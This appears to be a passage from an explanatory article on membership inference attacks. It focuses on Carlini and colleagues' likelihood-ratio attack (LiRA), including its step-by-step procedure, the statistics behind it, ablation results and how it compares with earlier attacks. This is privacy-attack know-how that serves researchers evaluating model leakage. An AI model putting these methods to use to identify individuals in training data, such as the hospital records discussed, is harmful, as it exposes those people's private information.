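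| Data | Non-members per member | LOSS attack | Shadow-model attack | Merlin | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 1 | 73% | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| Purchases | 2 | 58% | 62% | 84% | 99% |
| Purchases | 10 | 21% | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| News articles | 1 | 58% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| News articles | 2 | 41% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| News articles | 10 | 12% | 67% | 74% | 93% |

With ten non-members per member, the LOSS attack's precision on news articles was 12%, compared with 9% for flagging articles at random. On purchase data, its advantage barely changed while its precision fell sharply. The Morgan attack kept its precision, and Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are highly vulnerable even when members are rare.

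That conclusion holds for very few people. Morgan's advantage on purchases was 0.1% at its most precise setting, so it found roughly ten of the 10,000 members. On news articles it found about 40. With so few flagged records, one extra false alarm can move the precision by several points, and on purchases Merlin's precision at ten to one varied by about 14 points between runs. Morgan is still a working example of attack A, since its balanced accuracy is barely above chance but the few people it identifies would have good reason to object.

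#### When the threshold does not carry over

An attacker who picks a threshold on one model has to assume that the false-positive rate will be about the same on the target. A similar assumption failed in genetics. Homer and colleagues had calculated the false-positive rate of their DNA test from statistical theory, without trying it on people who were in neither the mixture nor the reference group. In *Needles in the Haystack* (2009), Braun, Rowe and colleagues built two pools of over 1,000 women each from a breast cancer study, then ran the test on 200 other women from the study who were in neither pool. At a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 5%, the test placed 138 of the 200 (69%) in one of the pools.

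The theory assumed that the genetic positions are independent and that everyone comes from exactly the same population. Neighbouring positions are correlated, and even small departures from the assumptions add up over almost half a million positions. The false-positive rate was 94.5% for 90 Americans of European descent from another project and 100% for 90 Yoruba people. With only 50,000 positions spread across the genome, the rate for the 200 women fell to 21%, while the test still caught 96% of the members.

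Braun and colleagues also found that members and non-members had clearly different scores, so the pooled data did leak information. The difficulty was choosing a threshold without already having a list of members.

### How much does the prior matter?

The usual reply to the base-rate argument is that no single prior is right. Priors of 10% or 1% describe an attacker who searches a large population, but many attackers target one person they already know a good deal about. An employer may know, for example, that an employee attended a certain clinic in the month when it was recruiting for a study. A data owner who plans for a 1% prior is assuming that no attacker will ever have better information. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) advises data owners to consider every prior between 0 and 1, because outside information depends on the context and can change over time.

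A weak attack can be precise when the prior is high. If the employer is already 80% sure, a positive result from the attack on the hospital network raises that to about 93%. But most of that certainty came from what the employer already knew, just as most of the precision in Rezaei and Liu's test came from having five members for every non-member. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attack threatens privacy only if it significantly shifts what the attacker already believed. By that standard, a weak attack with a high prior is not much of a threat. An attacker who goes from 10% to 95% sure has learned far more from the model.

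The TPR and FPR do not depend on the prior, so readers of a paper that reports them can apply the prior that fits their own situation. The prior also doesn't change the order of the records, as long as it is the same for every record. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* shows that it shifts every record's score by the same amount, so it is needed only to interpret the score as a probability. An attacker with a low prior works down the same ranked list as one with a high prior but has to stop sooner.

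The FPR depends on who the non-members are. The dog network produced different FPRs for unseen dogs, generated dogs, and cats, and Braun and colleagues' rates ranged from 69% to 100% depending on where the people came from. A published FPR of 0.1% was measured on one population of non-members, so an attacker who tests a different population may get a very different rate.

An attacker can also directly limit the expected share of wrong claims among the records flagged as members. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a method that estimates how likely each record is to be a non-member, adjusts the estimates for the number of records tested, and flags only as many as the chosen limit allows. In the experiments, the share of wrong claims mostly stayed within the limit. The method can be added to other attacks, including LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership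 Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiRA's precision also often drops substantially when at most one tested record in ten is a member.

The LOSS attack ranks the easiest records highest. If those records are no likelier to be members than the rest, no choice of limit or threshold can help. A better attack has to compare each record's loss with what would be normal for that record.

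## How does the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini et al. work?

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) compares the target model's output on a record with what is normal for that record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that includes the record, and measures each one's confidence in the record's correct class. The attacker then checks which half the target's confidence fits better. Shokri and colleagues also trained shadow models, but they pooled the outputs for all the records of a class, so their attack captured only what outputs for members of that class look like in general.

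### Some records are harder than others

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each of four photographs, they compared the losses of the models that had trained on it with the losses of the models that had not. A photograph is an inlier if models that have not trained on it give it a low loss, and an outlier if they give it a high loss. It is easy to fit if models that have trained on it reach a very low loss, and hard to fit if their loss stays higher. Both inliers and outliers can be easy or hard to fit.

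Records differ in their typical loss and in how much training on them lowers it, so one loss threshold does not suit them all. A loss of 0.03 is weak evidence of membership for an easy photograph, but strong evidence for a strange one that models usually misclassify unless they have trained on it.

### A test between two kinds of model

Imagine repeating the target's training many times, each time with a fresh random training set. If every training set includes the record, the results are IN models. If none does, they are OUT models. The attacker holds a single model *f*, the target, and has to decide which collection it came from. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the target is as an IN model than as an OUT model:

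$$\Lambda(f) = \frac{p(f \mid \text{IN})}{p(f \mid \text{OUT})}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that this is the best quantity to use. Among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one that flags a record when the ratio exceeds a threshold catches the most members. Suppose that a model's confidence in some record can only be low, medium or high:

| Model's confidence | Share of OUT models | Share of IN models | Ratio |
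|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Medium | 39% | 50% | 1.3 |
| High | 1% | 30% | 30 |

An attacker who accepts an FPR of 1% can flag every "high" answer and catch 30% of the members. Flagging one in 39 of the "medium" answers would produce the same number of false alarms but catch only 1.3% of the members. A threshold on the ratio flags the answers that catch the most members per false alarm.

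Nobody can calculate the ratio for a whole neural network, because that would require knowing the probability of each setting of its many parameters. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the network with a single number, its loss on the record in question. The attacker needs only the distributions of that loss among IN models and among OUT models, and can estimate both with shadow models. The lemma's guarantee then covers only tests based on this loss.

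Sablayrolles and colleagues had already given a reason to think that little is lost. They assume that training ends at parameters θ with a probability proportional to e<sup>−L/T</sup>, where *L* is the total loss on the training records and *T* is a "temperature" that sets how random the training is. Adding a record *z* to the training set adds one term to *L*. If the attacker knows the other training records, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio becomes

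$$\frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}$$

Here ℓ(θ, *z*) is the model's loss on the record, and τ(*z*) is the record's typical loss under models not trained on it, with extra weight on the lower losses. The formula depends on the parameters only through the loss, and it gives each record its own threshold, τ(*z*).

Real training only roughly follows this assumption, and there is some evidence that other queries can reveal more. Long and colleagues found a census record that their attack could never detect by querying the record itself. They detected it in about 15% of the models, with no false alarms, by querying other records instead.

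### Why LiRA uses the logit scale

An attacker with a few hundred shadow models cannot estimate the distribution of each record's losses in detail. Carlini and colleagues therefore assume that the values follow a normal distribution, which requires estimating only a mean and a variance. But neither the loss nor the probability of the correct class is close to normally distributed.

The probability *p* lies between 0 and 1, and its values pile up near 1 for inliers and near 0 for outliers. A bell curve centred on 0.99 would place much of its area above 1, where no probability can be. The loss cannot go below 0 and has a long tail on the other side. LiRA instead uses the logit-scaled confidence:

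$$\phi(p) = \log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

This score can take any value. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 4.6 when *p* is 0.99, and about −4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The logit also undoes the last step of a neural network, which turns a raw score *z* for each class into a probability:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}, \qquad 1 - p_y = \frac{\sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Dividing the first by the second removes the common denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

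$$\phi(p_y) = z_y - \log \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i}$$

The last term is a smooth version of the maximum, so φ is roughly the correct class's raw score minus the highest raw score among the other classes. If the raw scores are 4, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct, φ is about 1.87, while subtracting the highest other score gives 2.

The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−φ</sup>), so evenly spaced scores of 5, 6 and 7 give unevenly spaced losses of 0.0067, 0.0025 and 0.0009. If φ follows a bell curve around 6, the distribution of losses is lopsided, with most of them close to zero. Carlini and colleagues plotted the probabilities, the losses and the logit scores, and found that only the logit scores fit a pair of bell curves well. They do not prove that φ is normally distributed.

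### Online LiRA, step by step

The full version of the attack tests one record as follows:

1. Draw a random dataset from the population.
2. Add the record to the dataset, train an IN model on it, query that model with the record, and store the score φ.
3. Remove the record from the dataset, train an OUT model on the rest, and store its score in the same way.
4. Repeat until there are *N* shadow models, half of them IN and half OUT. Most of the experiments used 256.
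5. Calculate the mean and variance of the IN scores (μ<sub>in</sub> and σ²<sub>in</sub>) and of the OUT scores (μ<sub>out</sub> and σ²<sub>out</sub>).
6. Query the target model with the record and calculate its score, φ<sub>obs</sub>.
7. Divide the height of the IN bell curve at φ<sub>obs</sub> by the height of the OUT bell curve at the same point.

The result is the likelihood ratio. The attacker flags the record if the ratio exceeds a threshold, and can use the same threshold for all records because the ratio already accounts for how difficult each one is. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, writes out its logarithm:

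$$\log \Lambda = \frac{(\phi_{\text{obs}} - \mu_{\text{out}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{out}}^2} - \frac{(\phi_{\text{obs}} - \mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{in}}^2} + \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}}$$

The first term grows as the target's score moves away from the OUT mean, and the second lowers the total as the score moves away from the IN mean. The last term corrects for the widths of the curves, since a narrow curve is taller than a wide one.

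Training 256 models for every record would be too slow, so the attacker uses the same 256 shadow models for all records. Each shadow model trains on a random half of a pool of records, with the halves chosen so that every record is in exactly half of the training sets. Each model then serves as an IN model for the records it trained on and as an OUT model for the rest. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, this takes 256 models instead of 12.8 million. Each took six minutes to train, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours.

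### An easy photograph and a hard one

Suppose that an attacker tests two photographs against the same target, and that all four bell curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Easy photograph | Hard photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the OUT models | 6 | −1 |
| Mean score of the IN models | 7 | 4 |
| Target's score | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Target's probability for the correct class | 0.9985 | 0.971 |
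| Target's loss | 0.0015 | 0.030 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | about 22,000 |

When the two variances are equal, Brännvall's formula simplifies to

$$\log \Lambda = \frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma^2}\left(\phi_{\text{obs}} - \frac{\mu_{\text{in}} + \mu_{\text{out}}}{2}\right)$$

For the easy photograph, the target's score of 6.5 is halfway between the two means, so the bracket is 0, the ratio is 1, and the attacker has learned nothing. For the hard photograph, the gap between the means is 5 and the score is 2 above the midpoint of 1.5. The log ratio is 5 × 2 = 10, so the ratio is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000.

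The LOSS attack ranks the two photographs in the opposite order, because the easy photograph's loss is 20 times lower. Any threshold that flags the hard photograph therefore also flags the easy one. Under LiRA, the easy photograph can hardly ever give strong evidence of membership, because training on it changes its score so little. For its likelihood ratio to reach 22,000, the target model would have to give it a score of 16.5, which means a probability within 0.0000001 of 1.

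The likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds of membership, just as the ratio of the TPR to the FPR does. An attacker who starts out 1% sure that each photograph was in the training set becomes more than 99% sure about the hard one and stays 1% sure about the easy one.

That certainty depends on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre. The target's score of 3.5 is 4.5 standard deviations above the OUT mean, and a normal distribution puts about three values in a million that high. With 128 OUT models, the attacker has no observations near that point. If the true curve has a thicker tail, the real ratio could be far smaller, so using the ratio to rank records is safer than reading it as a probability.

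The spread of the scores also matters. Suppose the IN and OUT models have the same mean score of 4 for some record, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the IN scores and 2 for the OUT scores. A target score of 4 then gives a likelihood ratio of 4, because the IN scores are clustered more tightly around that value. An attack that compares only means could not distinguish members from non-members for this record.

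### Offline LiRA

In the online attack, the attacker has to train new models after learning which records to test. In the offline version, the attacker trains the shadow models in advance on random data, so they are all OUT models for any record tested later. The attacker then knows which scores are normal for a model that has not trained on the record, but not how much training on it would change the score.

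Without an IN curve there is no ratio to calculate. The attacker instead calculates how likely an OUT model would be to give a score at least as high as the target's:

$$p_{\text{out}} = \Pr[Z \geq \phi_{\text{obs}}], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)$$

Carlini and colleagues use 1 minus this probability as the membership score, so a higher score means the record is more likely to be a member. *p*<sub>out</sub> is an unremarkable 31% for the easy photograph and about 0.0003% for the hard one. According to a paper on LiRA by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, the attacker flags a record as a member when *p*<sub>out</sub> is below the FPR the attacker will accept.

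The offline attack can flag a record on weak evidence because it has no IN curve. Suppose a record has an OUT mean of 6 and an IN mean of 6.2, and the target's score is 8.5. Only 0.6% of OUT models would score that high, so an offline attacker who accepts an FPR of 1% flags the record. But that score is nearly as unusual for an IN model, and the online ratio is only 1.6. The name "LiRA" can refer to either version, so readers may need to check which one a paper means. For example, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses it for the offline attack unless it specifies otherwise.

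### Making the attack work in practice

#### Querying altered copies

Developers often train image models on altered copies of each photograph as well as the original, for example copies that are mirrored or shifted by a few pixels. Because a member's altered copies also influenced the model, the attacker can query the target and the shadow models with the same kinds of copies. For the CIFAR-10 models, each image has 162 possible versions, since it can be mirrored or not and has nine possible horizontal shifts and nine vertical ones.

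LiRA fits a bell curve with one dimension per copy. Each copy has its own mean, but all the copies share one variance. LiRA treats their scores as independent, so the log ratios add up. If the mirror image of the hard photograph had the same means and target score as the original, the combined log ratio would be 20, and the ratio would rise from 22,000 to about 485 million. That is surely too high, because a model that is confident about a photograph is usually confident about its mirror image too. The extra queries can still improve the ranking of records by averaging out some of the noise in a single answer.

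#### A formula that survives rounding

Computers commonly store probabilities with about seven significant digits. If a model's probability *p* for the correct class is 0.99999999, the computer rounds it to 1, so 1 − *p* becomes 0 and its logarithm is undefined. Adding a tiny constant avoids the error but gives all such records the same score. In tests by Jayaraman and colleagues, this kind of rounding gave hundreds of non-members a loss of exactly zero.

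Carlini and colleagues avoid the subtraction by adding up the probabilities of the other classes:

$$\phi = \log p_y - \log \sum_{i \neq y} p_i$$

The two formulas are mathematically identical, but a computer can accurately store a very small number such as 0.00000001 and not one such as 0.99999999. This version requires the whole prediction vector, not just the probability of the correct class. If the service also returns the raw scores, Carlini and colleagues recommend using the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which avoids the problem.

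#### Sharing a variance when models are few

Estimating a variance accurately takes more data than estimating a mean. With eight shadow models, the attacker has four IN scores and four OUT scores per record. A variance estimated from four normally distributed values is less than half the true variance about a third of the time. Halving the variance doubles the log of the likelihood ratio, which would turn a ratio of 22,000 into 485 million and push a record to the top of the list by chance.

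With fewer than 64 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a separate mean for each record but using one IN variance and one OUT variance for all records. Brännvall criticises this rule as abrupt, because the attack ignores the spread of each record's own scores below the cut-off and relies on it entirely above. He proposes a Bayesian estimate that starts from the shared variance and gives more weight to the record's own scores as the number of models grows.

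### What LiRA took from earlier attacks

Comparing a target model with models that have not seen the record predates LiRA. In 2018, Long and colleagues described the choice between an IN and an OUT hypothesis. They first looked for vulnerable records, those with few or no close neighbours in the attacker's data, because a model trained on a near-copy of a record may behave as if it had trained on the record itself. They then trained reference models without the record, smoothed those models' losses into a continuous curve, and calculated how often an OUT model would have a loss as low as the target's. They flagged the record if this probability was below a cut-off such as 1%.

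This method is very close to offline LiRA, differing in which records it tests and the shape of the curve it fits. Long and colleagues joined the observed losses with a piecewise cubic curve. Carlini and colleagues object that such a curve can be very inaccurate below the lowest observed loss, where an attacker must look to keep false alarms very rare. LiRA fits a bell curve instead and tests every record.

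Carlini and colleagues name the work of Sablayrolles and colleagues as their most direct influence. To estimate the threshold τ(*z*), Sablayrolles and colleagues trained 30 shadow models on random halves of 30,000 photographs. Each photograph was in the training data of about 15 models, and its threshold was the loss that best separated those models from the other 15. The attack was right 77.6% of the time, against 77.1% with a single threshold. They blamed the small gain on noisy estimates and went back to one threshold for their larger experiments. But a gain at low FPRs would hardly have changed the accuracy.

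Their threshold is roughly the midpoint between the average IN and OUT losses, which corresponds to the bracket in Brännvall's simplified formula. LiRA also multiplies the bracket by the gap between the means and divides it by the variance. A score two points above the midpoint therefore counts for more when training on the record changes the score by a large and consistent amount.

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, needed only OUT models. They subtract the average score of models that have not trained on the record from the target's score, and call this difficulty calibration:

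$$s_{\text{cal}} = s(\text{target}, z) - \text{average of } s(\text{OUT models}, z)$$

The score can be the loss with its sign reversed, the highest probability in the vector, or the size of the gradient. An easy non-member gets equally high scores from the target and the other models, so the difference is close to zero. Watson and colleagues mostly used a single reference model, and the best threshold was often barely above zero. They also propose that attackers who have the target's parameters continue training the target on other data and use the result as the reference model, since networks tend to forget unusual training records first.

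*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) points out that the method's subtraction greatly raises the scores of some non-members with medium or large losses. Suppose that a non-member has a loss of 2.0 on the target and 3.0 on the reference model, and a member has losses of 0.01 and 0.5. The calibrated scores are 1.0 and 0.49, so the non-member looks more like a member, even though the target gives its correct class a probability of only 0.14. On the logit scale, the differences are about 1.1 for the non-member and 4.2 for the member, which ranks them correctly. Online LiRA also uses the scores of IN models. If IN models have an average score of 3 for the non-member and the standard deviations are 1, its target score of −1.9 is about 70,000 times more likely under the OUT distribution than under the IN distribution.

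Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) developed a similar test at about the same time as LiRA, in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. In their "Attack R", the attacker computes the record's loss under many OUT models and sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of those losses. For an FPR of 5%, the threshold is the loss that 5% of the OUT models fall below. Carlini and colleagues point out that *N* models cannot support an FPR below 1/*N* with this method, so 256 models are too few for 0.1%. LiRA avoids this limit by using a bell curve, provided that the curve fits the data well.

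Ye and colleagues object that Carlini and colleagues measured success by trying every possible threshold and reading off the TPR at each FPR, whereas a real attacker has to choose a threshold beforehand. A likelihood ratio of 100, for instance, does not directly correspond to any FPR. Attack R sets its threshold from a chosen FPR, and offline LiRA can do the same using *p*<sub>out</sub>. An attacker using online LiRA can estimate a threshold by running the attack on shadow models, but the estimate may not hold for the target model.

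### What the attack assumes

The attacker needs to know the target's architecture, its training algorithm and the population its training data came from (for example through a related dataset), according to Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*. The attacker also needs the record's true class and a target that returns probabilities. Xu and Tan (2025) write in *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models* that collecting enough labelled data for the shadow models can be difficult.

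Xu and Tan also report that LiRA tends to miss members with low "self-influence", meaning that training on them barely changes the model's answer on them. This follows from the formula, because a small gap between the IN and OUT means keeps the ratio close to 1. Their definition of self-influence almost guarantees a strong correlation with membership score, which they present as a new finding. They define it as the target's logit score minus the average logit score of models that have not trained on the record, which is offline LiRA's score before dividing by the spread.

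In their main experiments, Carlini and colleagues also gave the attacker an unusual advantage. They drew the training sets of the target and shadow models from the same pool, largely because some of the datasets were small. Each model trained on a random half of the pool, so a shadow model shared about half of its training records with the target. Real attackers would rarely have any of those records, and Shokri and colleagues kept the target's and the shadow models' training data separate. LiRA worked just as well in a test with no overlap, but it caught fewer members when the shadow data came from a different source than the target's.

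## What did LiRA achieve, and which parts of it matter?

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA mainly on three image datasets and one text dataset. They trained each target model on a random half of its dataset and used the other half as non-members.

| Data | Target model | Training records | Test accuracy | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 25,000 | 90% or 92% (the paper gives both) | 256 |
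| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 25,000 | 60% | 256 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | About 500,000 | 65% | 64 |
| WikiText-103 | Small GPT-2 | About 500,000 sentences | Not applicable | 256 |

ResNets are a standard family of image networks. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia text, and GPT-2 is a language model that predicts how a text continues, so a record in that experiment is a sentence rather than a labelled picture. All three image networks classified every training picture correctly. The researchers ran each attack ten times on every dataset except ImageNet and reported the results across all ten runs.

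### How much better is it than earlier attacks?

Carlini and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks against the same targets, using 256 shadow models for each attack that needed them. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, followed by balanced accuracy. A dash means the attack does not apply directly to language models.

| Attack | TPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR, CIFAR-100 | TPR, WikiText-103 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
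|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | – | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Song and Mittal | 0.1% | 1.4% | – | 59.5% | 77.3% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Watson and colleagues | 1.3% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 59.1% | 70.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | – | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

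With 25 false alarms each on CIFAR-10, LiRA finds about 2,100 members and the shadow-model attack finds about 75, although their balanced accuracies differ by only four percentage points. If one in ten tested records were a member, about 90% of the records LiRA flags would be members, compared with about 25% for the shadow-model attack.

The shadow-model attack even had some help in this comparison, because its shadow models shared part of their training data with the target.

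The attacks that adjust for the difficulty of each record have the highest TPRs and mostly the lowest balanced accuracies. The most extreme example is Long and colleagues' attack, which identified more CIFAR-10 members than any other earlier attack. It could not score well on average because, in this test, it made guesses only for the 10% of records farthest from their nearest neighbour. Neither setting a threshold for each class nor querying the target on 100 noisy copies of a record, as Merlin does, helped at low FPRs.

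The paper's abstract describes LiRA as ten times more powerful than earlier attacks at low FPRs. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA is closer to four times as powerful as the best earlier attack on both CIFAR datasets. The tenfold claim fits an FPR of 0.001%, where LiRA identifies 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with at most 0.1% and 0.9% for earlier attacks. These figures are less precise because ten runs with 25,000 non-members each allow only two or three false positives in total at that rate.

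On WikiText-103, LiRA's lead nearly vanishes, with a TPR of 1.4% against 1.1% for Watson and colleagues' attack. Sablayrolles and colleagues' attack has a slightly higher balanced accuracy than LiRA, 65.7% against 65.6%, so LiRA does not beat every earlier attack on every measure, contrary to the abstract. Comparing the target with other models still matters a great deal for text, because the LOSS attack, which makes no such comparison, has a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. Sentences presumably differ so much in how predictable they are that a single loss threshold does not help the attacker distinguish members from non-members.

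LiRA's AUC was higher on image datasets with a larger gap between training and test accuracy, but its TPR at low FPRs did not follow this pattern. LiRA confidently identified more members on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although the CIFAR-10 network generalised much better.

Carlini and colleagues put their results for the purchase and hospital data in an appendix because they consider these datasets too simple to support general conclusions about privacy, and they encourage others to stop using them. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR was 4.1% on purchases and 33.2% on hospital stays, the highest figure in the paper. Results from a simple network trained on a simple table may reveal little about modern image models, but the hospital dataset is the only one of the six that holds patient records.

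### What does each ingredient add?

LiRA differs from the LOSS attack in four ways, and Carlini and colleagues added them one at a time. The table shows the online attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 | Hospital stays | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| + separate threshold for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 2.7% |
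| + logit scaling | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| + bell curves | 5.6% | 24.1% | 1.4% | 33.2% | 4.1% |
| + queries on altered copies | 8.4% | 27.6% | – | – | – |

The altered copies apply only to the CIFAR models, since the others trained on unaltered records.

The attack depends on setting a separate threshold for each record. With a single threshold, the LOSS attack reached a TPR of only 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing, even with logit scaling and extra queries. Per-record thresholds raise the TPR to 1.7%, and the result is essentially Sablayrolles and colleagues' attack. Fitting bell curves then adds the most on the CIFAR data, raising the TPR about threefold on CIFAR-10 and more than eightfold on CIFAR-100.

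Logit scaling looks useless or harmful on its own. It cuts the TPR on CIFAR-100 from 7.4% to 2.8% and on purchases from 2.7% to 0.2%. This is probably because an attack with only a threshold ranks records by their distance from it, and that distance is misleading on the logit scale. For example, an easy photograph might have mean scores of 6 for OUT models and 7 for IN models, and a hard one −1 and 4. If the target's scores are 8.5 and 3.5, both are 2 above their midpoints, so they tie. On the loss scale, the hard photograph is roughly 0.64 below its midpoint and the easy one about 0.0015, so the hard one sensibly ranks higher. The bell curves solve the problem on the logit scale by accounting for the gap between the two means and how much the scores vary.

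Fitting bell curves without logit scaling often did worse too, since losses do not follow a bell curve, so the two steps have to go together. In the offline attack, though, logit scaling alone helps on the images, raising the TPR on CIFAR-10 from 1.3% to 4.7%. Fitting bell curves adds nothing there, and using altered copies brings the TPR to 7.1%.

Carlini and colleagues tried LiRA with the probability of the correct class, the loss, and several versions of the logit score. The choice of score barely affected average performance, with AUCs all between 68% and 72%, but it changed the TPRs at low FPRs by orders of magnitude. Even two mathematically identical formulas for the logit score gave different results.

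#### Online or offline

On the four main datasets, the offline attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most a fifth lower than that of the online attack with the same number of shadow models. An attacker can therefore avoid training new models for every batch of records there with little loss in TPR. The gap was larger on the simpler datasets in the appendix, where the offline attack reached 24.6% on hospital stays, against 33.2% online, and 1.4% on purchases, against 4.1%.

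#### The number of shadow models

On CIFAR-10, training more than 64 shadow models had diminishing returns. With fewer than 64, the attack quickly got worse unless it used shared variances. With shared variances, 16 shadow models came close to the best attack in the comparison, which used up to 256.

Separate variances help only slightly when there are many shadow models. With 1,024 models, switching to shared variances lowered the TPR from 8.4% to 7.9%. Each record's mean score therefore matters far more than its spread, at least on CIFAR-10. Training 16 models takes about an hour and a half, compared with 26 hours for 256.

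#### The number of queries

Querying the target on mirrored and shifted copies of a photograph raised the TPR at both FPRs:

| Queries per photograph | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original only) | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (with the mirror image) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 18 (mirrored and shifted) | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 (every possible copy) | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Querying the target on a picture and its mirror image gives most of the gain. Going from 18 copies to 162 adds nothing, probably because the target's outputs on copies of the same picture are strongly correlated. This helps the attacker because two queries per record are easy to make and attract little attention.

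### What if the attacker guesses wrong?

In the main experiments, Carlini and colleagues trained the shadow models on data from the same pool as the target's, with the same architecture and settings. They then relaxed these conditions one after another.

#### Different data

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" tests whether LiRA needs the attacker's data to overlap with the target model's training set, as it could in the main experiments. The test uses CINIC-10, which adds 210,000 ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10 in the same ten classes. The target and 128 OUT models were each trained on 50,000 pictures. The attack worked as well with no overlap as when overlap was possible, which answers the most obvious objection to the main experiments.

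The attack's TPR at low FPRs fell when the shadow models' training data came from a different source than the target's, with the target trained on CIFAR-10 pictures and the shadow models on the ImageNet pictures. The AUC was much higher than before, which the researchers do not explain. This is another case in which the two metrics moved in opposite directions.

#### Different training

To test wrong guesses about the training procedure, they used 64 shadow models with shared variances:

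- **Architecture.** The targets were three plain convolutional networks and three wide ResNets of different sizes. The attack did best with shadow models of the target's own architecture, but a similar one, such as a wide ResNet half as wide, cost almost nothing.
- **Optimiser.** This is the rule that turns the gradients into parameter changes. The choice among three common ones made little difference, whether the target or the attacker used them.
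- **Augmentation.** Of the three, knowing how the owner altered the training photographs mattered most. The attacker uses this knowledge twice, to train the shadow models and to choose the copies for the extra queries.

Stronger augmentation also made the target harder to attack. Rahmani and colleagues later found that knowing the target's augmentation made the attack up to five times more successful when the target used a single augmentation policy. But when the target combined several techniques, the attack did better with shadow models trained in the ordinary way.

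#### Models that someone else trained

Researchers who train their own target models may accidentally make them easy to attack, so Carlini and colleagues also attacked public CIFAR-10 models that another developer had trained on all 50,000 of the dataset's official training photographs. They used the developer's code to train 256 shadow models, each on 50,000 photographs drawn at random from all 60,000. Each photograph was in the training data of about 213 shadow models and missing from only 43, so the attack worked best with shared variances.

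LiRA identified about 5% of the members of a public ResNet-34 at an FPR of 0.1%. When the shadow models were smaller or larger ResNets, it still identified about 4%. It did better against a ResNet-18 than against MobileNet-v2, a compact network for phones. The result shows that leakage is not limited to the researchers' own models, although the attacker had the unusual advantage of the developer's training code and a pool of data that included every training photograph.

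### Equal accuracy gaps, unequal exposure

The gap between training and test accuracy had long been the usual warning sign for leakage, and it still works for average measures. In a conference talk on the paper, Carlini and colleagues said the gap almost completely predicts an attack's accuracy. LiRA let them check whether it also predicts how many members an attacker can identify with confidence.

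Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes with different optimisers and augmentations. They plotted LiRA's true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate of 0.1% against the gap between each network's training and test accuracy. The TPR generally rose with the gap, but some networks with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in TPR. Shokri and colleagues had already seen a smaller mismatch between gap and attack success when they compared Google's and Amazon's models.

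The likely reason is again that accuracy doesn't measure how confident a network is. Suppose two networks both classify every training photograph correctly and 92% of new ones. For an unusual photograph, OUT models of both kinds give the correct class a probability of 0.1. After training on it, one network gives 0.55, just enough to classify it correctly, and the other gives 0.99. On the logit scale, the first has moved from −2.2 to 0.2 and the second from −2.2 to 4.6. Both networks have the same gap between training and test accuracy, but the second gives the attacker far stronger evidence that the photograph was in its training set.

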